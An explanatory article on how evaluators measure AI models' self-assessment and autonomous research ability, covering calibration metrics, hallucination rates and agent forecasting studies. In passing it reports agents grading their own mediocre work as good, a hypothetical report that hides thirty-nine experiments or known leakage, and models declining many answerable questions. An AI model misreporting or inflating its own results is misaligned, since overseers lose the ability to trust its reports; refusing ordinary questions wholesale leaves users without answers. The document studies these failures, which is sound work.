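# Measuring self-assessment and autonomous research ability in general-purpose AI models

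## What is being measured, and how does a test of a model work?

A general-purpose AI model is trained to handle many kinds of task, such as answering legal questions, writing software and reading charts. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. As people give these models longer jobs, evaluators have begun to measure two of their abilities. Self-assessment is a model's judgement of its own work, such as a stated chance that an answer is right. Autonomous research ability is how well a model carries a research task from question to result without a person directing it. AI developers, universities and independent research groups test both, and the results inform decisions about how far to trust a model with unsupervised work and what safeguards it needs.

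Machines did research before general-purpose models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces AI scientists back to Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to decide between them and revised the probability it gave to each. Adam worked only in a narrow area of biology. The newer claim is that a general-purpose model can also do research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The significance of such an announcement depends on what was measured and how.

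### An overnight run

Suppose a researcher has a small image classifier, a program that sorts photographs of leaves into ten species and gets 81 in 100 right. One evening she gives a language model the program's code, a folder of labelled photographs and the use of one graphics card, and asks for a better classifier by morning. A language model can only take in and produce text, so she runs it inside a harness, which is software that passes the model's commands to a code runner, returns the results and keeps notes between steps. The model and harness together form an agent, a system that uses tools over many steps. During the night the agent rewrites the training code, runs forty experiments and picks the version with the best score, 88 in 100. It gives a 90% probability that the result will hold on new photographs, and writes a two-page report.

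The leaf example is invented, but people do work this way. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research in mathematics and machine learning, describes an agent that implements ideas, runs evaluations and updates a written report without waiting for human input between experiments. The researcher checks in occasionally and changes the priorities.

### Tasks, graders and benchmarks

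To turn that night into a test, an evaluator has to specify what the agent receives and what counts as success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the complete record of a trial. The outcome is the state of things when the trial ends, which may differ from what the agent has written about it. For example, a flight-booking agent can say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the leaf example, the 88 is the agent's statement, and the outcome is the saved classifier. To find out how good the classifier is, the evaluator has to run it on photographs that the agent never had.

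The grader is whatever assigns the score. A program, like the one used for the hidden photographs, is fast and repeatable but can only grade what someone could reduce to a rule. Another model could mark the two-page report against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, but its marks vary from run to run and need checking against those of human experts. Experts can also do the grading, but they are slow and expensive.

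A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a common way of scoring, so that different models face the same test. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 82 hand-written tasks that imitate the daily work of a research intern. Each task is a folder containing an instruction, a settings file, a recipe for the agent's computer environment, a reference solution and a script that tests the result. The leaf job could easily be set up this way. The reference solution might be a training program known to reach 87 in 100, and the script would run the agent's classifier on the hidden photographs and return a pass or a fail.

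The resulting score reflects both the model and the harness. When Wang and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, in three harnesses, it passed 62.2% of the tasks in Claude Code, 64.6% in Hermes Agent and 68.3% in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simplest of them. The highest and lowest scores differ by five tasks out of 82, so luck may explain part of the gap. Evaluators run several trials of each task because results vary by chance from one trial to the next. As Anthropic points out, an agent that succeeds three times in four will pass three trials in a row only about 42% of the time.

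### Four things called self-assessment

Researchers use "self-assessment" for at least four activities, and a model can be good at one of them and poor at another.

**Predicting success** means giving a probability. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity as P(IS), "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent running model *M* succeeds on task *t* | *I*)

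Here *I* stands for the information available when someone asks. At six in the evening, that is the instruction and the existing code. By midnight it also includes half a night's log, and by morning it includes the finished classifier. The leaf agent could therefore give three different numbers, and an evaluator could compare each with the outcome. One night cannot show whether 90% was the right number, since the result either holds or does not. Measuring calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right, takes many such statements. "Self-assessment" is meant loosely here, because in these experiments a separate agent, running the same model as the one that did the work, makes the estimate.

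**Finding errors** means identifying a fault and where it lies. Kaddour and colleagues give an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue whose software needed a repair. A reviewing agent given the ordinary instruction to judge whether the repair was correct put the chance that it was at 85%. A reviewing agent told to look for problems found that a later step in the code would still drop the new information, and put the chance at 25%. The repair failed. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but it shows that a reviewer can give a plausible probability without having looked for the fault. In the leaf example, the equivalent test is whether the agent notices that pictures of the same plant are in both the training set and the test set.

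**Grading finished work** means rating its quality. An engineer at Anthropic, building a harness for writing whole applications, found that agents tended to praise their own output confidently even when a human observer would call it mediocre. The engineer then gave the grading to a separate agent. In early runs, that agent identified real problems but still graded the work wrongly, arguing that the problems did not matter much and approving it. More prompting and several rounds of correction made the grading agent stricter. These are one engineer's observations from product work, reported without counts.

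**Reporting honestly** means that the report agrees with what happened. Suppose the leaf agent reports the 88 and leaves out the other thirty-nine experiments. Every number in the report is true, but readers will think too highly of the classifier, because the best of forty noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Honesty is separate from correctness. If the agent never detected the duplicated plants, a report of 88 is a faithful account of a mistaken result. The report is misleading if the transcript shows that the agent detected them and the report omits them.

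An evaluator needs the transcript to tell these cases apart, and outsiders often don't have it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of the 24 automated research systems it examined had released their code, but only nine had released execution traces or the random seeds that let someone repeat a run.

### Autonomy and research skill

Autonomy is how little direction a person gives, while research skill is how good the result is. King proposes six levels of scientific autonomy, from 0, where the machine performs only the calculations a person requests, to 5, where it finds important problems and pursues them without human intervention. The leaf run is at about level 3, since the agent selects and runs its own experiments but the researcher sets the question and the limits. King wants autonomy reported separately from capability, reliability and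 scientific significance, because a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and web search, attaches the same warning to its scale.

An agent's autonomy can differ from its capability because an autonomy level describes who made the decisions, and the researcher can change that with one sentence. If she tells the agent to ask before every experiment, its autonomy drops but the model stays the same, and the classifier may well improve. OpenAI reported that, over six months of its researchers' own use, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, so some of those successes were partly the human's work. An agent can also work all night without asking a question and deliver a classifier that has memorised its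 test photographs. A very capable system may run under close supervision for safety or legal reasons.

A single level also leaves out a lot of detail. Ding and colleagues split it into initiative (who picks the problem), judgment (who decides whether a result is valid), execution, iteration and accountability. The leaf agent would rate high on execution and iteration and low on initiative. Judgment is less straightforward. Of the nine systems in their sample that fed results back into the next step, seven did so through an internal measure such as a benchmark score. Only one, a materials-science platform older than language-model agents, used a physical measurement to choose what to try next. Like the seven, the leaf agent relies on an internal measure, its accuracy figure, and nothing in the loop tests whether that figure still means what it should.

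These labels are rough. In a check of ten systems, a second coder working from abstracts alone agreed with the survey's autonomy level for only five. Breadth is also a weak sign of skill, because a pipeline can cover every stage from idea to manuscript and still produce a poor manuscript. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) cautions against reading wider coverage of the research workflow as reliable autonomous research.

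### Why evaluators study the two abilities together

Without the person, self-assessment becomes part of the research. The leaf agent must decide forty times during the night whether the last result is real and whether to build on it, and at some point it must decide that it has finished.

Suppose that at seven in the evening a faulty line of code copies some of the test photographs into the training folder. Every later score is too high. By comparing these scores, the agent ends up keeping the version that memorises best, and both its 90% figure and its report rely on them. A colleague who checked the folder at half past seven would have caught the error. Anthropic says one reason agents are harder to evaluate than models that answer once is that mistakes "can propagate and compound". For the same reason, the engineer who built the application harness told the planning agent to leave out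 fine technical detail, where an error would affect all the later work.

Suppose a project has twenty steps, an agent has a 97% chance of getting each one right, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. The whole project comes out right 0.97²⁰ of the time, or about 54%. If the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, the chance per step rises to 98.5% and the chance for the project to about 74%, even though its first attempts are no better. Real projects are less tidy, since some errors are harmless and others come in clusters, but better self-checking can still raise a research score by itself.

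The accuracy of an agent's self-assessment also affects how much human attention a project needs. Kaddour and colleagues note that if an agent's stated confidence is reliable, people can accept its high-confidence results and review the rest. Otherwise, delegating work to it becomes dangerous. One model they tested predicted a 77% success rate on tasks where it succeeded 22% of the time.

### How much of research a test covers

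In an earlier study, the research group Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers, who described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiments and results. That description is too coarse to show what a benchmark leaves out. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is much more detailed. It divides research at a leading AI company into over sixty tasks in six categories, as a counterpart to O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. OpenAI adopted the categories as phases for sorting its own agents' work.

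| Phase | Work it includes | In the overnight run |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | The researcher chose the problem; the agent chose which experiments to continue |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The agent proposed changes to the training method |
| Build | Code and datasets | It rewrote the training code |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | It ran forty experiments on one graphics card |
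| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | It compared the scores and picked a version |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | It wrote the report |

A grader that runs the classifier on hidden photographs measures the combined result of designing, building, running and some analysis. The score would be the same if the agent had made up its report. The score also reflects little of the agent's ability to decide what to work on, because whoever wrote the instruction had already made most of those decisions. This is true of any benchmark that gives the agent a ready-made problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI made a similar complaint about the tasks that METR, an independent evaluation group, uses to estimate how long a job AI can complete. Fine-tuning a small language model is different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear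 criterion of success.

A good score in one part of research also does not imply a good score in another. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. These estimates come from jobs that researchers had chosen to hand over. Contributors to *ZGCM-1*, rating their own project task by task, likewise saw much more room for autonomy in operational work than in design. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision to drop a project takes one line, whereas the code for it takes thousands.

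Epoch AI's taxonomy is a first attempt, based on a literature review and brainstorming. Epoch AI concedes that AI systems might eventually make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. The taxonomy also classifies work by type and doesn't cover how carefully it is done. Wang and colleagues compared their benchmark with eleven earlier ones for AI research and judged that none of them tested qualities such as careful verification or awareness of uncertainty. They had an interest in finding that gap because they built their benchmark to fill it.

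## How is a model's confidence in its answers scored?

Awareness of uncertainty is easiest to test on short questions with known answers. The leaf agent gave only one probability in a whole night, but an evaluator with a long list of factual questions can collect thousands and check each against the correct answer.

### Getting a number out of a model

The obvious way to score a model's confidence is to ask it to add a percentage to its answer. This works even with a model that outsiders can reach only through a chat window. But the model writes "90%" in the same way as it writes the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the figure matches how often such answers are right.

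Language models generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so an evaluator can also use those probabilities to measure confidence. The probability of the exact wording of an answer is a poor measure because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them even if the model has no doubt that the answer is Washington. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by showing the model its proposed answer and asking whether it was (A) true or (B) false. The model's confidence, written P(True), is the probability it gives to "(A)". The evaluator needs access to the probabilities, which not every developer provides. The method also relies on the model to judge its own answer, which it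 may find too plausible.

Another option is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Each date looked plausible alone, and only the disagreement showed that the model was guessing. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, which is wrong either way. At least five of those answers must have agreed with each other, so a model that repeats a mistake will look certain by this measure. Correct answers can also differ, as when ten requests to name a river in France produce ten different rivers. Repeated sampling also takes more computation, and with long answers someone has to decide when two of them agree.

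### Three scores on ten questions

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives 90% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90% for five answers, all of which are correct, and 30% for the other five, one of which is correct.

To find the **calibration error**, the evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps according to the size of the bins:

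calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the average confidence in the bin and acc_b is the share of its answers that are right. All of A's answers fall in one bin, so its error is |0.90 − 0.60| = 0.30. B's answers fall in two bins. Average confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 1.00 in the first, and they are 0.30 and 0.20 in the second. Both gaps are 0.10, so B's error is 0.10. B is underconfident on half of the questions and overconfident by the same amount on the other half, so its average confidence equals its success rate of 60% and its overall overconfidence is zero.

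The **Brier score** is the average squared distance between each stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The Brier score is the average of (p_i − y_i)² over all answers, where p_i is the stated probability that answer i is right, and y_i is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that assigns 50% to every answer scores 0.25. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. A scores (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, and B scores (5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.09.

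**Discrimination** is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). To draw the curve, an evaluator lowers a cut-off from 100% to 0% and plots, at each point, the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

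discrimination = (W + ½T) / (R × F)

R and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers, W is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and T is the number of tied pairs. Both models have 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. All of A's pairs are ties, so it scores 0.50, which is no better than chance. For B, W is 20 and T is 4. Counting each tie as half, B scores 22/24, or 0.92.

The table adds a model C, which also gets six right and says 60% every time.

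| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B: 90% on five, 30% on five | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| C: always 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no help in deciding which answers to check. Discrimination can also mislead, since a model that gave 2% confidence to every right answer and 1% to every wrong one would score a perfect 1.00, even though its confidence in the right answers was far too low.

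The Brier score reflects both faults. It equals a calibration part (the squared gaps) minus a separation part (how far the success rates of the bins spread around the overall rate) plus a part that depends only on the overall success rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For A that is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33, and for B it is 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.09. Because of the last part, Brier scores from an easy test and a hard test are not comparable. Kadavath and colleagues had this problem with programming questions. Small models nearly always got them wrong, so giving every answer a low probability produced a good Brier score without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

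Ten questions are also far too few to measure calibration. With five answers at 90% confidence, the closest possible results are four or five right, each 0.10 away from 90%. Five answers at 30% also miss by at least 0.10. B therefore has the lowest calibration error possible with those stated confidences on ten questions. The error also depends on how the answers are binned. If an evaluator put all of B's answers into a single bin, B's error would drop to zero. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while other researchers space the bins evenly.

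### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested four models ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Nearly all of the tests used pure language models, which are trained only to continue text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated, even on logic questions that were hard for it. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But it was sensitive to format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, apparently because the model was biased against that option.

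They then had the models answer open questions in trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and programming, and rate their own answers with P(True). Without examples in the prompt, the ratings were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With twenty examples, the ratings became reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers.

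P(True) can only be computed once there is an answer to judge. The researchers also wanted a probability that the model could give from the question alone, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and trained it, with an added output, to predict the share that were correct. If 20 were correct, the target was two-thirds. On new trivia questions, discrimination was 0.86.

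The same predictor, trained only on trivia, carried over unevenly to other subjects. Its discrimination was 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on Python programming and 0.61 on story completion. The arithmetic results show why one score is not enough. The predictor ranked the questions in nearly the right order, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that its Brier score, 0.194, was not much better than it would get by giving every answer a 50% chance of being right. After training on all four subjects, its discrimination on arithmetic rose only to 0.99, but its Brier score improved to 0.042.

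A predictor like this might only have learned which questions are hard in general. To check, the researchers compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's. The effect was small, so the result is weak evidence that models know their own abilities and better evidence that they can recognise hard questions.

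### What later training changed

Today's models have had more training than those of 2022. After learning to continue text, they go through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Learning to continue text favours calibration, because the training score depends on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that assigns 90% where 60% is right can improve its score by lowering that probability. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily favour calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

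Kadavath and colleagues had already seen something similar in a quick side experiment in their 2022 paper. A simple change of "temperature", dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities, largely fixed the calibration on three tests. With two options, this turns a confidence of 95% into 76%. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change could not undo.

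By 2026 that warning looked justified for hard questions. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested agents on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions; GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; and Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be harder still. The agents' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.12 on SimpleQA, 0.45 on GPQA and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam. Using the average token probability of the agent's last step as the confidence score gave similar errors. Adjusting the temperature reduced the error of this second score from 0.42 to 0.14 on GPQA, but only from 0.69 to 0.44 on Humanity's Last Exam.

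Even where rescaling worked, it left discrimination on GPQA at 0.61, meaning a right answer still outranked a wrong one only about six times in ten. Rescaling lowers all the confidences together without changing their order, so it doesn't help someone decide which answers to check. Asking for a percentage did about as well as reading probabilities, at 0.59 on GPQA and 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam. These were agents with tools, so some of the error may come from uncertainty that builds up over several steps.

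Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that all the models they tested were overconfident, though most predicted their own success better than chance. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they found no steady improvement with size. Newer and larger models were generally no better than older and smaller ones at telling which tasks they would succeed at, except for Anthropic's Claude models. Barkan and colleagues also let models attempt or refuse tasks on which failure carried a penalty. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they took on tasks they should have refused.

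### How right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that overconfidence persists because of the tests themselves. Suppose that model B is allowed to decline, and does so on the five questions where its confidence is 30%. It then has five right answers and no wrong ones, while model A, which answered all ten questions, has six right and four wrong. On a test that counts only right answers, A scores higher, 60% to 50%.

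If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Any guess with some chance of success is therefore worth making, and a developer that trains or selects models by their scores on such tests will favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers on a scale and may give partial credit.

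Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0.5, A scores 6 − 4 = 2 and B scores 5. Kalai and colleagues want this in the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, because they expect a few specialised tests of guessing to have little influence beside dozens that reward it.

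The argument proves that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from it. Measuring that would take an experiment that trained similar models under the two kinds of marking. Not everyone wants the penalty applied to every task. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent company that tests AI models, agreed that marking without a penalty pushes models to attempt every question, but said that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features. That seems right when someone will run the code and discard what fails. But if an agent works alone and nobody checks the results, presenting a failed repair as finished does the same harm as inventing a fact.

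### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

The company's own test, AA-Omniscience, gives models a reason to decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described the original version, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The model has no web search or other tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a), and the main score is

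Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. The instructions do not state that threshold, so a model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will decline questions on which it is 70% sure, although answering them would raise its score on average.

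In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate". A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, and the rate is

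hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The denominator contains only the questions that the model did not get fully right, so the rate is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) keeps this definition but drops questions that had become too easy.

The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's models guess far less often. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) placed Google's newest model first in the company's overall ranking, and *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gave its rate as 11%, up from 4% for the weaker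 Gemini 4 Argon. The rate also varies with effort, as Carbon's is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

The 59% is the share of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, not the share of all its answers that are false. A model that gets 80 questions in 100 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8 has a hallucination rate of 12/20, or 60%. A model that gets 40 right, gets 18 wrong and declines 42 has a rate of 18/60, or 30%, even though it gives more wrong answers and half as many right ones. The November leaderboard has a real example. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the index, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it fails to get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%.

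How often a model guesses depends on more than how much it knows, and developers can change it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate on the older questions fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Developers now get some reward for lowering the rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's overall ranking and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. A model that only cut its rate from 59% to 11% would gain 2.4 points out of 100, enough to change the order near the top.

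A model can also get a low rate of false answers by declining too many questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the subject correctly on 38.8% of questions. Llama gave false descriptions on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined far more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions on the same benchmark, which makes a model much less useful. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist, where declining is always right. The models that declined most often on these also tended to decline more on real concepts, so some of what looks like awareness of ignorance is general caution.

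The hallucination rate does not show whether a model declined the questions it would have got wrong, because it does not record how the model would have answered them. An evaluator could find out by asking those questions again and requiring an answer. If the model then got nearly all of them wrong, it was right to decline them. If it did as well on them as on the questions it had chosen to answer, its refusals were unrelated to what it knew.

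## Can an agent predict or recognise its own success on a long task?

The same scores work for whole tasks, with the agent stating one probability of success per task instead of one per answer. Evaluators ask for this probability before, during or after the task, or at more than one of these points.

The researcher with the leaf classifier could use each answer differently. An estimate before the work could help her decide whether to hand the job over, or which of several to choose. If the estimate fell sharply during the night, she could stop the run or step in before it used more computing time. In the morning, she could accept a result with a high estimate and check one with a low one. To choose between jobs, she only needs the estimates to put them in the right order, which is called discrimination. If she plans to accept every result above 90% without reading it, she also needs calibration,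 because she is relying on the number itself.

### Three estimates of the same repair

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates of success before, during and after software repairs. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs that involve an average of 107 lines of code in four files. A second agent running the same model gave the estimates. Before the repair, it saw the task and the existing code. During the repair, it read the record of the work at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, one reviewing agent judged whether the repair was correct, and another was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. All of these agents could read files but could not see test results.

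In the table, the first number in each pair is overconfidence in percentage points and the second is discrimination, where 0.50 is chance.

| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35, 0.62 | +39, 0.58 | +26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77, 0.53 | +55, 0.51 | +40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37, 0.64 | +34, 0.55 | +20, 0.64 |

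In the ordinary review after the work, Gemini put its success rate at 77%, against an actual rate of 22%. GPT estimated 73% against an actual 35%, and Claude 61% against 27%. Gemini's estimates before the work were even worse, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another. Asking several models would not have helped much. Before the work, all three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

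For every model, the estimate before the work separated successes from failures better than the ordinary review did, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one task, the agent's repair to a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser failed. The agent that saw only the task had estimated a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on the exact name of a setting in another program. The reviewer saw tidy code with a name filled in and estimated an 82% chance.

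This result is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, GPT's 0.62 is compatible with any value from 0.50 to 0.75, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The results for all three models point in the same direction, but they are not independent confirmations because the models worked on the same 100 tasks.

### Bad probabilities or bad decisions?

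An overconfident forecast does harm when someone acts on it, and sometimes the agent itself uses the forecast to decide whether to attempt a task. Barkan and colleagues studied both forecasts and decisions. In their first experiment, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before predicting the result. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve.

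In the second experiment, each model played a contractor and received offers of nine programming jobs, one after another. A job paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code, and the model could decline it. On average, half of the jobs were tasks that all the models could solve, and the other half were tasks that none could. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could solve would average 50 cents per job offered. The models were told the outcome of every job they accepted and were instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

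GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates over the nine jobs, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth job, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose although its discrimination did not improve. A contractor can earn more by accepting only the jobs it ranks highest, even if its ranking does not improve. If 70% of the jobs in the top half of its ranking are solvable, accepting only that half earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20 per job offered, whereas accepting everything earns nothing.

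A model that takes too many jobs might have bad probabilities, or it might have good ones and ignore them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues compared each decision with the probability the model had just stated. If the probabilities guide the decisions, there should be a cut-off above which the model accepts and below which it declines. They fitted a separate cut-off for each amount of money w that the model had made so far, and these cut-offs reproduced nearly all of the decisions. At the cut-off, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, which means that

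cut-off = [u(w) − u(w − 1)] / [u(w + 1) − u(w − 1)]

Here u(w) is the value the model places on having w dollars. If every dollar is worth the same, the cut-off is 50%. The models' cut-offs were generally higher, which economists call risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues conclude from this analysis that the models' estimates were at fault, not their decisions. For example, a model with a cut-off of 65% that puts its chance of success at 80% is right to accept given that estimate, but if the true chance is 30%, it will usually lose the dollar.

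The conclusion is plausible, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. The researchers also checked that u(w) rises with wealth, as it should for a rational contractor, but the equation guarantees this for any cut-offs between 0 and 100%. A model that accepts nearly every job will fit a cut-off well, whatever its estimates. The fit is more informative for a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which declined about half the offers.

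### Doubt during the work

An alarm triggered by falling confidence would be useful only if confidence fell more on runs that were going to fail. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell on 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its success rate of 27%. GPT's went from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. The averages for successful and failed repairs stayed within five points of each other, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successful ones. A reviewer running the same Claude model gave an average estimate of 61% after seeing the finished code.

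Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in their third experiment. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro. They could run up to 70 commands per task and estimated their chance of success again after each one. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would solve, so their discrimination improved at first. Then their confidence gradually rose on the other tasks too, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than models without it.

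The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different models and tasks. They also gave the agents different roles. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an agent reading another agent's record, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. These differences in role and prompt alone could make the first agent more likely than the second to predict success.

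In web research, an estimate made midway through a task is also unreliable because it often concerns a search that the agent later drops. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models searched for the answers to hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. Discrimination was at most 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the last step. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5.

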